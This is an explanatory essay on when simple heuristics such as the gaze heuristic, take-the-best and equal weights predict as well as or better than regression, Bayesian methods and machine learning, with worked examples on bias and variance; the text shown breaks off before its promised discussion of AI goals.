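# When simple heuristics outperform approximations of ideal reasoning, and what this implies for AI goals

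## What is the difference between ideal reasoning, an approximation of it, and a heuristic?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. Its standard model is the ideal reasoner, which uses all its information, updates its beliefs by the laws of probability and picks the action with the best expected result, with no limit on computation. People and machines can hardly ever reason this way in real situations, so statisticians and engineers build approximations, which are simplified versions of the ideal procedure. People and animals often use heuristics, which are decision rules that by design ignore part of the available information or skip part of the calculation. Since the 1970s, researchers have collected cases in which a heuristic does at least as well as an approximation. Much of that work is now called ecological rationality, the view that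 a rule is rational to the extent that it fits the structure of the environment where it is used.

### Two ways to catch a ball

To catch a fly ball, a baseball outfielder has to be in the right place when it comes down. One way to get there is to calculate the ball's trajectory. In *Embodied Heuristics*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2021) lists what this requires even without wind or spin: the angle and speed at which the ball left the bat, its mass, the friction of the air and the acceleration due to gravity. Estimating these numbers while looking at a small white dot in the sky is harder than solving the equation.

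The other way is the gaze heuristic. Once the ball is high, the fielder looks at it, starts running, and adjusts speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. If the ball is still climbing, the fielder runs so that its image rises at a constant rate.

A little algebra explains why this leads to the ball. McLeod and Dienes trace it to an analysis that Seville Chapman published in 1968. Suppose the ball flies in a parabola and lands after T seconds. Its height at time t is then ½·g·t·(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The ball travels horizontally at speed v towards a fielder who runs in at constant speed u and arrives exactly on time, so the gap between them is (v + u)(T − t). The tangent of the angle of gaze α is the height divided by the gap:

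tan α = g·t / 2(v + u)

The factor (T − t) cancels, and what remains grows at a constant rate. If the fielder sees the climb speed up, the ball will pass overhead, and if the climb slows down, the ball will drop in front. The fielder can correct either error without knowing v, T or the landing point.

"Keep the angle constant" is thus a simplification. When the tangent of the angle rises steadily, the angle rises more and more slowly. McLeod, Reed and Dienes built a simulated fielder that follows this pattern, and its paths were indistinguishable from those of real fielders running for the same balls.

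The two methods would also make fielders move differently. A fielder who had computed the landing point could sprint straight there and wait. Real fielders tend to catch the ball on the run, sometimes along a slight arc. Gigerenzer also cites experiments in which even experienced players were poor at saying where a ball would land. Brown University (2010) reported a virtual-reality test in which Fink, Foo and Warren compared the trajectory model with two angle-tracking theories. Warren said the result contradicted the popular idea that people carry a model of physical laws in their heads.

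### The ideal reasoner

Trajectory calculation is one small application of a much larger ideal. The ideal reasoner has a degree of belief in every hypothesis and revises it by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H), the prior, is the probability of hypothesis H before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing evidence E if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of seeing E, whether or not H is true. P(H | E) is the probability the reasoner gives H after seeing E.

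A puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the rule. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In this city 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness who gets the colour right 80% of the time says the cab was Blue. The chance that a cab is Blue and the witness calls it Blue is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, and the chance that it is Green and the witness calls it Blue is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. So P(E) is 0.29, and the probability that the cab was Blue is 0.12/0.29, about 0.41. The most common answer among several hundred people was 0.8, which matches the witness's accuracy but doesn't account for the mix of cabs in the city.

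Beliefs alone do not settle what to do. For that the ideal reasoner computes the expected utility of each action:

V = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

Each xᵢ is a possible consequence of the action, pᵢ is its probability, u(xᵢ) is its utility (a number for how much the agent wants it), and Σ means adding up over all the consequences. If utility is measured in euros, a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has a V of 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, V falls to 0, so the ideal reasoner prefers the first gamble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms (for instance, never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) chooses as if maximising a sum of this kind. The theorem describes only the pattern of choices, so the agent need not actually calculate the sum.

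The most general formal version of the ideal is AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, updates by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers have built simplified versions that can be run.

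Ideal reasoning is demanding even on modest problems, because the axioms of probability require the reasoner to know every logical consequence of what it believes. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian decision theory, pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

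### Principled approximations

An approximation is principled when someone derives it from the ideal procedure and can say what each simplification gave up. Undoing the simplifications recovers the ideal procedure. For example, *No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) simulates controllers for catching a ball, including one that estimates the positions and velocities of the ball and runner, assumes that errors follow a bell curve, treats the physics as linear, and computes the best way to run given those estimates and assumptions. Multiple linear regression, which is widely used in social science, is another example. It finds the weights on a set of predictors that minimise the squared error in the available data. Those weights are also the Bayesian answer if the true relation is linear, the noise follows a bell curve and the prior is flat.

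People usually hope that reasoning improves as it gets closer to the ideal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a common version of this view in philosophy, in which the ideal agent sets the standard and real agents should come as close to it as they can. That standard can be far out of reach. Testing 140 independent beliefs for consistency means checking 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of true and false, about 1.4 × 10⁴², which Christopher Cherniak estimated would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. Defenders of the ideal reply that a careful adult who checks more beliefs than a young child is still more rational than the child. They compare their method to physics, where students first learn about motion without friction. But *Resource Bounded Agents* points out that many philosophers treat their idealized results as final, while physicists later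 add the friction back in.

### What makes a heuristic different

A similar worry led Herbert Simon to start the modern study of heuristics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he aimed to include the properties of the choosing organism in the definition of rational behaviour. His best-known proposal is satisficing, which means setting an aspiration level, looking at options one at a time, and taking the first that meets that level. For example, a house seller who wants €300,000 turns down an offer of €270,000 and accepts the next one, of €310,000, even if a later buyer would have offered €340,000. The seller doesn't need to estimate probabilities or list all possible buyers.

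Simon's view on whether satisficing is a poor substitute for maximising is less clear than his admirers sometimes suggest. He wrote that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he at first saw satisficing as a substitute. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) instead emphasises his view that the task matters as much as the mind. For example, chess has a best line of play, but nobody can find it, however clever they are.

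In the 1970s, the word "heuristic" came to be associated with error. Simon and the mathematician George Polya had used it to mean a tool for finding things out, and programmers had used heuristics to make computers smart. Then Kahneman and Tversky published experiments like the cab problem, in which people's answers broke a rule of probability or logic. They explained the errors by heuristics such as "availability" (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind). They said that heuristics are often useful, but they designed nearly every experiment to show a violation, and "heuristics and biases" became a single phrase. In the 1990s, Gigerenzer and his colleagues revived the earlier, positive sense. They insisted on writing each heuristic as an explicit procedure, with rules for searching, stopping and deciding, so that one could test it against its rivals. Kahneman and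 Tversky thought the dispute was mostly about terminology, but it seems to be about more than that, since the two camps disagree about whether departing from the laws of probability is in itself a mistake.

The gaze heuristic does not fit well with the older view that a heuristic approximates the ideal, giving up some accuracy to save effort. The rule contains no estimate of the landing point, and even with a faster brain, a fielder using it would not be calculating a trajectory. Gigerenzer adds that the rule changes the goal from knowing where the ball will land to meeting it. Gigerenzer and Brighton also reject the older view's implication that more information and computation can do harm only by taking more effort. They describe less-is-more effects, in which using more information or computation lowers accuracy even when it takes no extra effort.

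The boundary blurs in places. One can reach the rule "give every predictor the same weight" by starting from regression and not estimating the weights, and the psychologist Robin Dawes, who made such rules famous, presented them as good approximations. A heuristic can also be optimal. When Höfer and colleagues let a simulated fielder learn by trial and error from camera images, without random noise, it ended up with a version of Chapman's rule. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a model in which the main catching heuristics are optimal as long as the catcher has time to track the ball continuously, and the catcher relies on prediction in other conditions. So "heuristic" describes how an agent reaches a decision, regardless of how good the decision is.

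Copying the ideal may also be the wrong description because in some situations the ideal is not well defined. Savage confined his theory to what he called small worlds, such as lotteries, in which one can list every possible state of the world and every consequence in advance. He thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory more widely, and gave chess and planning a picnic as examples. *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (Gigerenzer, 2019) separates the two problems. The rules of chess fix every possible game, but there are about 10¹²⁰ of them, so the obstacle is computation, and faster computers help. Planning a picnic is a large-world problem, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Faster computers can't supply that list, and without it expected utility is a sum over unknown terms, which leaves an approximation with no well-defined target.

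### Two cities and four cues

A small example shows how the rules differ in practice. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, asked which of two German cities has more inhabitants, given some facts about each. A fact that helps with the prediction is a cue. The validity of a cue is C/(C + W), where C counts the pairs of cities in which going by that cue alone gives the right answer and W those in which it gives the wrong one. Pairs in which both cities have the cue, or neither does, are left out. Here are four cues with invented numbers, and two invented cities:

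| Cue | Right (C) | Wrong (W) | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional capital | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | no | no |
| Top-division football team | 32 | 8 | 0.80 | yes | no |
| University | 42 | 18 | 0.70 | no | yes |
| Long-distance rail station | 39 | 26 | 0.60 | no | yes |

Take-the-best goes through the cues from most to least valid and decides by the first one on which the options differ. Neither city is a regional capital, so the search moves on to football. A has a team and B does not. The answer is A, and nobody looks at the university or the station. (In the original version there is a step before all this: someone who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one.)

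Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and gives every cue the same weight. One cue favours A and two favour B, so tallying picks B.

A weighted sum needs a weight for each cue, which regression would estimate from data on other cities. Suppose being a capital adds 400,000 inhabitants, a football team 200,000, a university 150,000 and a station 100,000. A then scores 200,000 and B scores 250,000, so the weighted sum picks B, as tallying does. If a university added only 100,000 and a station 50,000, B would score 150,000 to A's 200,000, and the weighted sum would pick A, as take-the-best does.

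The weights in the second set are in the ratio 1, ½, ¼, ⅛. Each is larger than all the later ones combined, so later cues can't outweigh an earlier one. Gigerenzer calls such weights noncompensatory. With them, a weighted sum that uses the same order of cues must give the same answer as take-the-best, but it takes more work.

Take-the-best checked two cues here, and the other rules checked all four. Michael Bishop works through a similar case in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics* (2006), asking which of two American cities has the higher rate of homelessness. Of the six possible pairs, four needed one cue, one needed two, and one needed them all. These counts somewhat understate the work involved, because someone has to know the validities and sort the cues before the search can start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to this omission. A weighted sum also takes preparation, and it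 takes more than take-the-best if the weights have to allow for overlap between cues (university cities may tend to have railway stations too), which take-the-best ignores.

### What "outperform" can mean

People may mean different things when they say that a heuristic outperforms a more elaborate method, and evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the others.

The boldest claim for heuristics is that they can be more accurate even when computation is unlimited and information is free. Gigerenzer defines the less-is-more effect as one strategy predicting better than another while using only part of the other's information. Take-the-best and tallying have done this against regression in many tests, but regression is only an approximation of ideal reasoning. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot make an ideal Bayesian decision-maker worse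 off in expectation. His theorem covers a single agent with definite probabilities, and it calculates expectation from the agent's own beliefs, so it gives no guarantee to an agent whose prior is badly wrong. It can fail in strategic situations and where probabilities are imprecise. Within those limits, any method that loses to a heuristic on accuracy is an imperfect attempt to implement the ideal.

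A more modest claim is that the heuristic does better once we count the time and effort that thinking takes. Savage's bettor should guess the digit of π rather than calculate it. A politician who wants the shortest tour of the 50 largest American cities has about 3 × 10⁶² routes to compare. Comparing them all would give a better route than driving to the nearest unvisited city each time, but it would not finish before the election, so the politician does well to use the simpler rule.

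The remaining claim is about robustness, meaning how well a method holds up when the world differs from what its designer assumed. In the simulations by Höfer and colleagues, both the predictive controllers and the better angle-based ones caught the ball almost perfectly under ideal conditions. When the researchers added air resistance that the predictive controllers' model left out, those controllers ran to the wrong place. The angle-based rules kept working because they don't rely on a model of the air. But robustness to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to another. Under heavy random noise in the ball's flight and in the runner's senses and movements, the angle-based rules missed, while the predictive controllers performed only slightly worse than before.

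## How often have simple rules beaten more complex methods?

In published comparisons, simple rules have often predicted new cases at least as well as more complex methods, mainly when there were few examples to learn from. When there were plenty of examples, simple rules have usually been a few percentage points less accurate than strong complex methods.

In most of these comparisons, researchers take a data set with known answers, such as the populations of 83 German cities, and split it at random into a training set and a test set. They use the training set to work out each method's weights or order of cues, then count how often the method is right on the test set. They repeat this over many random splits and average the results, a procedure called cross-validation. A method can be very good at fitting (reproducing the answers in the training set) and still predict badly. Repeating the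 comparison with larger training sets gives a learning curve, which shows how accuracy changes with the number of examples.

### Equal weights

The earliest tests compared statistical formulas with experts. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, added a formula that gives every predictor the same weight. To use it, a researcher puts the predictors on a common scale and decides beforehand whether a high value of each should raise or lower the prediction. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

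| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat regression in two of the three data sets. Dawes's list shows three wins in four studies because it counts the grades twice, once for each group of judges who predicted them, although the students and their grades were the same both times.

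Regression won clearly on the largest data set, which had 78 patients per predictor. By Dawes's rule of thumb, regression needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor to predict better than equal weights. The Illinois data had nine per predictor. At Oregon the regression weights came from half the sample, or about 18 students per predictor, so the two methods should have been close. Equal weights did better by 0.10, but with only 111 students, some of that could be luck.

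The exact weights matter much less than their signs. Take two uncorrelated predictors X and Y, each with variance 1, and compare the formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y. Their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so the correlation between them is 4/5, or 0.80. The two formulas make similar predictions even though each gives more weight to a different predictor. But X + Y and X − Y, which differ only in the sign of Y, have a correlation of zero. Dawes tested 10,000 sets of random weights on each of the three data sets above, fixing only the signs in advance. On average, the random weights did better than the average judge in all three. He concluded that experts are good at choosing predictors and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them.

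Dawes also cites a study in which loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average. Linear models scored about 78%, and the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, scored highest, at 80%. With 60 firms, the gap between 78% and 80% is only about one firm.

### Twenty data sets

Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that these early comparisons were slightly uneven, because regression weights were estimated on one half of the data and tested on the other, while equal weights were not tested this way. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999. They collected 20 data sets, ten of them from a regression textbook, and turned each into paired comparisons, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They split every data set in half 1,000 times and estimated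 everything from the training half, including the direction of each cue for tallying, which weights cues equally.

Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, list the percentage of test pairs that each method got right:

| Method | Yes/no cues | Cues as full numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist (take-the-best with cues in random order) | 65 | |
| Regression | 68 | 76 |
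| Tallying | 69 | |
| Take-the-best | 71 | 76 |
| Naive Bayes | 73 | |

With yes/no cues, regression fitted the training halves better than the two main heuristics did, but predicted the test halves less accurately. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per decision on average, compared with 7.7 for regression and tallying. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences of decision theorists to guess the result, the audiences consistently said that take-the-best would be 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than regression, and nobody guessed that it would win.

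Take-the-best's famous win is less impressive given the other numbers in the table. The researchers had reduced each numerical cue to two values, so a school's writing score became "high" or "low". This discarded information that regression can use. When both methods used the full numbers, regression's accuracy rose from 68% to 76%, the same as take-the-best's. A tie is still a good result for a rule that uses so little information.

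Naive Bayes, which Gigerenzer and Brighton's chart of this comparison omits, beat take-the-best by two points on yes/no cues. It combines the validities of all the cues by the laws of probability but, like take-the-best, ignores any overlap between cues. So the best method for yes/no cues was a very crude simplification of ideal reasoning.

### The dispute over German cities

Regression is also a fairly weak benchmark when the outcome is not a simple sum of the cues. In 2003 Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and two colleagues tested take-the-best on the German cities against four methods that can pick up more complicated patterns: a neural network, two methods that compare each new case with stored examples, and C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, take-the-best matched or beat all four when the training set was small or moderate, up to 40% of the total.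 With larger training sets, the complex methods did better.

In 2006 Brighton found that Chater and his colleagues had tested each method on all of the data, including the part it had trained on, which inflates the scores of methods that memorise. For example, a method that memorises every training example and gets 60% of new ones right would, if it trained on 80% of the data, score 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60% = 92% on the whole set. A rule that is right 74% of the time on old and new cases alike would score only 74%, though it predicts new cases better. The distortion grows with the training set, so it could produce the kind of crossing that Chater and his colleagues found.

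Brighton reran the contest, testing only on cities outside the training set. This time take-the-best beat every rival at every sample size. It also beat CART, another program for building decision trees, which Gigerenzer and Brighton had thought might do better. Brighton then analysed 20 data sets and found the same pattern in most of them.

Brighton was right about testing on new cases, which is standard practice in machine learning. The choice of competing methods is more open to question. Chater and his colleagues had picked methods that psychologists use as models of the mind, and by 2006 machine learning had stronger ones. One was the random forest, which grows many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their predictions by majority vote. Another was the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin.

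### Learning from a handful of examples

Later studies tested the methods with very little training data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues used 19 of the 20 data sets and trained each method on two to ten objects. Tallying was slightly ahead with two objects, and take-the-best with full numbers was the most accurate from three objects on. It reached 74% accuracy after training on seven objects, and training on half of all the objects would have raised that only to 76%. Regression with yes/no cues never did better than checking the cues in random order, and regression with full numbers overtook tallying only at nine objects.

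With five to ten objects, take-the-best led the runner-up, a version of naive Bayes, by at least 5 points. Part of that lead may come from take-the-best having the full numbers here, while naive Bayes had only yes/no cues.

The results for naive Bayes also show that a small detail of the rival method can matter a lot. Two training objects make only one pair, so every cue that differs between them gets a validity of either 0 or 1. Naive Bayes multiplies such numbers, and the product is nearly always zero for both options, so it had to guess and scored 50%. When the researchers replaced the usual formula for validity, C/(C + W), with (C + 1)/(C + W + 2), which keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1, the score rose to 58%.

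A few objects are rarely enough to put the cues in the right order, but this mattered little, as the correlation between getting the order right and predicting well was never above 0.2. Getting the directions right mattered far more, as it had for Dawes. Two objects give the correct direction of a cue about 60% of the time, and ten objects about 80%. People can often supply the direction without any data, for instance by guessing that cities with high unemployment have more homelessness. Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked people for such guesses on ten of the data sets. On most of them, take-the-best did as well with the guessed directions as it would be expected to after learning from half of the objects.

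Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples* (2015), worked out how fast one can learn a direction. Suppose a cue points to the right option in 70% of pairs. Someone who sees a single pair and adopts the direction it suggests has a 0.7 chance of being right about the direction. The chance of deciding the next pair correctly is then

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Accuracy from going by the majority is 0.61 after three pairs and 0.63 after five. No amount of data can raise it above 0.70. The first pair therefore gives 83% of the cue's maximum accuracy, which is close to the worst case. For cues that are much more or much less reliable, the first pair gives an even larger share.

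They then tested several methods on 63 data sets, with between 13 and 601 objects each. With very few training pairs, tallying generally did best. By the time the training set contained half of the objects, tallying had dropped to last place:

| Method | Accuracy after training on half of the objects |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.747 |
| CART | 0.746 |
| Take-the-best | 0.743 |
| Best single cue | 0.734 |
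| Tallying | 0.725 |

Logistic regression (a form of regression for yes/no outcomes) and take-the-best differ by four pairs in a thousand. The single-cue rule, which picks one cue and never uses the others, is only 1.3 percentage points behind the leader. That result also helps explain why take-the-best does so well when cues keep their full numerical values. Two objects rarely have exactly the same value on a numerical cue, so if such a cue comes first in the order, take-the-best almost never gets to the next one.

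### Stronger rivals

*Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (Buckmann and Şimşek, 2017) tested heuristics against stronger methods than logistic regression and a single decision tree, including support vector machines and random forests, on 56 data sets from many fields. On average, the heuristics were a few percentage points less accurate than the best algorithm, but in many of the data sets a heuristic had the highest accuracy along part or all of the learning curve. This is probably the fairest large test of heuristics for comparing options, and its result is much less favourable to them than Brighton's was. It predates tabular foundation models, which are trained on a huge number of other tables before they are applied to a new one.

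The results are similar when the task is to estimate a quantity rather than compare two options. In *Estimating Quantities*, Woike, Hoffrage and Hertwig (2012) tested a heuristic called Zig-QEst on 99 data sets. It checks yes/no cues one at a time, alternating between cues that pick out very low values and cues that pick out very high ones. It stops at the first cue that applies and uses the average for the group that cue picks out as its estimate. Zig-QEst and a neural network tied for first when the methods were trained on half of the data, and linear regression did best when they were trained on three quarters. The network's advantage over the heuristic tended to be larger in data sets with more cases and smaller in those with more cues.

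Woike and colleagues put the more complex methods at a disadvantage, however. They fixed the network's one adjustable setting, which controls how much it smooths over the examples, at the same value for all 99 data sets. Someone using the network in practice would adjust it to the data. They also turned every numerical predictor into a yes/no cue, which suits a heuristic that reads only such cues. A simpler relative of Zig-QEst, which sorts out only the low values first, predicted poorly in the same comparison, so simplicity alone was not enough for good predictions.

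In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) instead used statistics to build the simple rule. Their procedure selects a few features, runs a regression on those alone, and rounds the weights to small whole numbers. A person can add up the resulting checklist mentally.

Jung and colleagues' main example is the decision whether to release a defendant before trial or set bail. Their rule uses two features, age and the number of earlier failures to appear in court. A 22-year-old gets 6 points for age, a 28-year-old gets 4, and one earlier failure adds 6. If the rule releases everyone who scores below 10.5, a 28-year-old with one earlier failure scores 10 and is released, while a 22-year-old with the same record scores 12 and has to post bail. On data from 165,000 cases, this kind of rule did almost exactly as well as a random forest with 64 features. The researchers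 estimate that it would release 84% of defendants, compared with the 69% whom judges released, and raise the share who fail to appear only from 13.3% to 13.6%. The 13.6% is partly estimated with a model, because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under the other decision. When the researchers allowed for facts that judges might see but the data leave out, this estimate usually changed by about one percentage point or less.

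This result seems to have occurred because the other 62 features added very little to the first two. Scarce data cannot explain it, since the random forest had tens of thousands of cases to learn from.

Complex methods add more in other fields. Jung and colleagues repeated the comparison on 22 public data sets with 38 features on average. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen positive case (a malignant cell, say) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Rules with at most five features had a mean AUC of 87%, about the same as logistic regression with all the features, while random forests had 92%. Jung and colleagues call this gap smaller than one might have thought. The simple rules ranked 13 pairs in 100 wrongly, compared with 8 for random forests, or about 60% more.

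They also offer a reason the loss is not larger. Suppose a full model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for positive and negative cases, and that simplifying the model amounts to adding random noise to the scores. Then the AUC falls slowly as the noise grows. For example, if the noise has half the variance of the scores within each group, an AUC of 92% drops to 87%. This explains how a simple rule can come close to a complex one. Simple rules can win for a different reason, related to the errors that complex methods make when they learn from small samples.

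### Forecasting

Spyros Makridakis started the M competitions, a long-running series of forecasting contests. Entrants receive many real data series, such as monthly sales figures, and predict how each one continues. The standard simple method is exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past values and gives the most recent ones the most weight. The main alternative in the early contests was ARIMA, a family of models that forecast from past values and past forecast errors. ARIMA showed no advantage over exponential smoothing when Makridakis and his colleagues compared forecasts with what happened next (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2022, *Wielding Occam's razor*). Many econometricians in the 1970s had thought very highly of ARIMA because it fitted past data better than any other method.

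Exponential smoothing has since become complicated too. It is now a family of 30 models, 19 of them usable in practice, and software tries them all on a series and keeps the one that seems best. Petropoulos and colleagues tested whether a shorter list would be enough. They used 50,045 monthly series from the M, M3 and M4 competitions and forecast 18 months ahead. They divided each method's average error by the error, on the past data, of simply predicting that each month will be the same as that month a year earlier, so lower numbers are better.

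Choosing among all 19 models gave an error of 1.046, and choosing among eight gave 0.942 in less than a third of the computing time. Most of this less-is-more effect came from leaving out four bad models, which forecasters already distrusted. These models let a trend multiply from month to month, which sometimes sends a forecast towards absurdly large values. Dropping only those four and choosing among the other 15 gave an error of 0.947.

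The ARIMA results are a better test of complexity as such. The researchers set a limit on how many terms a model could have and searched every model within it:

| Models to choose from | Error | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.938 | 0.14 |
| 70 | 0.931 | 4.3 |
| 495 | 0.941 | 255 |

Accuracy improves as the list gets longer, up to a point, and then gets worse. The differences in accuracy are small compared with the differences in computing time.

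In M5, which used daily retail sales, machine learning did much better than ARIMA had in the early contests. Winning entrants used LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A single LightGBM model can learn from all the series together, while exponential smoothing learns from one at a time, and many series are short. A LightGBM benchmark set up by Petropoulos and colleagues had about 8.8 million training examples, and complex methods tend to win with that much data.

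Exponential smoothing still had some success in M5, where a model based on it forecast individual products exceptionally well. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that large retailers could rely on short lists of traditional models without losing accuracy. Their argument is partly about the cost of computing. Walmart has around 2 billion combinations of product and store, so at one second per forecast, forecasting them all would take more than 60 years of processor time.

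## Why can ignoring information improve a prediction?

A method that learns from a sample also learns patterns that occur in it only by chance, and ignoring part of the data reduces how many of these it learns. A simple rule can therefore predict better than a complex one even when getting and using more information takes no time or effort. This works only if the rule doesn't lose too much accuracy by ignoring the rest. In many real data sets it loses very little, because the cues it ignores would rarely have changed the prediction.

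### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose someone trains a method on a sample and uses it to predict a quantity whose true value is f. A different sample would have led to a somewhat different prediction. Call the prediction p and its average over all possible samples m. The bias is the gap between m and f. The variance is the average of (p − m)², which measures how much the prediction depends on the sample. The observed outcome y also differs from f by random noise, which no method can predict.

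The error of a single prediction is then the sum of three gaps:

y − p = (y − f) + (f − m) + (m − p)

Squaring both sides and averaging turns these gaps into noise, squared bias and variance. Squaring also produces products of different gaps, but the products average out to zero. This is because f − m is a fixed number, the other two gaps each have an average of zero, and the noise in a new outcome has nothing to do with the training sample. What remains is

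expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

For example, suppose a quantity is truly 0.5 and each observation of it has a variance of 1. One person estimates it by averaging n observations. The average has no bias and a variance of 1/n, so its expected squared error is 1/n. Another person ignores the observations and always guesses 0. This guess has no variance and a bias of 0.5, so its squared error is always 0.25.

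| Observations | Error of the average | Error of guessing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The guess is more accurate when n is below 4, the two methods tie at n = 4, and the average is more accurate after that. If the observations were noisier, with a variance of 4, the tie would come at n = 16. But if the true value were 2, the guess would have an error of 4, and even a single observation would be more accurate. So ignoring the data helps when the data are few or noisy and the guess is not too far off. A compromise between the two methods, which statisticians call shrinkage, can do better than either, since half the average of four observations has an error of only 0.125.

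### Temperatures and burglaries

Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials to random samples of 30 days. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, and each further degree adds an adjustable number and lets the curve bend once more. As the degree increased, the curve fitted the 30 readings more closely, but its error on the other days fell only until degree 4 and then rose.

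Nobody knows the true curve behind London's weather, so this test cannot separate bias from variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore invented a town whose temperatures follow a curve of degree 3, plus noise, and again sampled 30 readings. Curves of degree 1 and 2 were biased, because they can't take the shape of a degree-3 curve. Curves of degree 3 and above had no bias, but their variance grew with each degree. The degree-2 curve predicted better than the degree-10 curve, although only the latter could match the true curve.

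A standard result for least-squares fitting is that the variance of the fitted curve, averaged over the days in the sample, equals the noise variance multiplied by k/n, where k is the number of adjustable numbers and n is the number of readings. That is 3/30, or 0.10 times the noise variance, for degree 2 and 11/30, or 0.37 times, for degree 10. The simpler curve can therefore have a squared bias of up to 0.27 times the noise variance before it does worse than the degree-10 curve on those days. The dependence on k/n also explains why Dawes's rule of thumb for regression was stated in observations per predictor.

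The invented town is fairly weak evidence for simplicity, though. The best curve there had degree 3, which is exactly the right form. The degree-2 curve beat only a curve with far more freedom than the problem required.

In an example from criminal profiling, the method that models the problem better is less accurate at first. *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* (Brighton, 2020) compares two ways of locating a burglar's home, using 15 burglaries that one person committed in Baltimore County while living at a single address. The centroid method averages the coordinates of the crimes. The other method assumes that crimes become exponentially rarer with distance from the home, and uses this to calculate the probability that each square on the map contains it. With all 15 crimes, the probability map was almost exactly right, and the centroid was about 1.5 km off.

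Brighton then repeatedly drew smaller sets from the 15 crimes. With fewer than nine crimes, the centroid was closer on average than the probability map. The centroid had a large bias at every sample size, but its prediction hardly changed between sets. The probability map's bias fell towards zero as the sets grew, but its predictions varied widely between small sets. This is only one burglar, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often. There is only one way to draw all 15 crimes, so both methods must have zero variance at that sample size, and the near-perfect result there may be partly due to luck.

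### Customers and insurance

Retailers often want to know which customers have stopped buying. Experienced managers use a hiatus rule, which counts a customer as inactive after, say, nine months without a purchase. The Pareto/NBD model estimates how often customers buy and how quickly they drop out, then calculates the probability that each one is still active. *The bias bias* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2015) describes a test by Wübben and Wangenheim, who gave the model 40 weeks of transactions and checked the predictions against the next 40 weeks.

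| Customers of | Hiatus rule | Pareto/NBD model |
|---|---|---|
| A clothing retailer | 83% | 75% |
| An airline | 77% | 74% |
| A music retailer | 77% | 77% |

Brighton and Gigerenzer attribute the rule's success to its low variance, since it has only one number to set and the model has several. This is plausible, but they don't break down the errors in this case. The cutoffs also came from managers who knew the business, so the rule included some information that the model lacked.

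A contest to predict who would buy insurance gives more direct evidence. Van der Putten and van Someren analysed eight classes of model entered in the contest and found that the differences in performance came overwhelmingly from variance. The winner was naive Bayes, which ignores any overlap between cues. Many contestants had tried simple models but dropped them for carefully tuned ones that fitted the training data better.

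Brighton and Gigerenzer use the term "bias bias" for the habit of worrying about whether a model can represent the truth while overlooking how much its predictions depend on the sample. They don't claim that simple models always have lower total error. Complexity can even reduce variance. For example, a random forest's predictions vary less from sample to sample than those of any one of its trees.

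### Take-the-best and its greedy version

A comparison with a closely related rule shows that take-the-best's low variance can't come only from having few adjustable parts.

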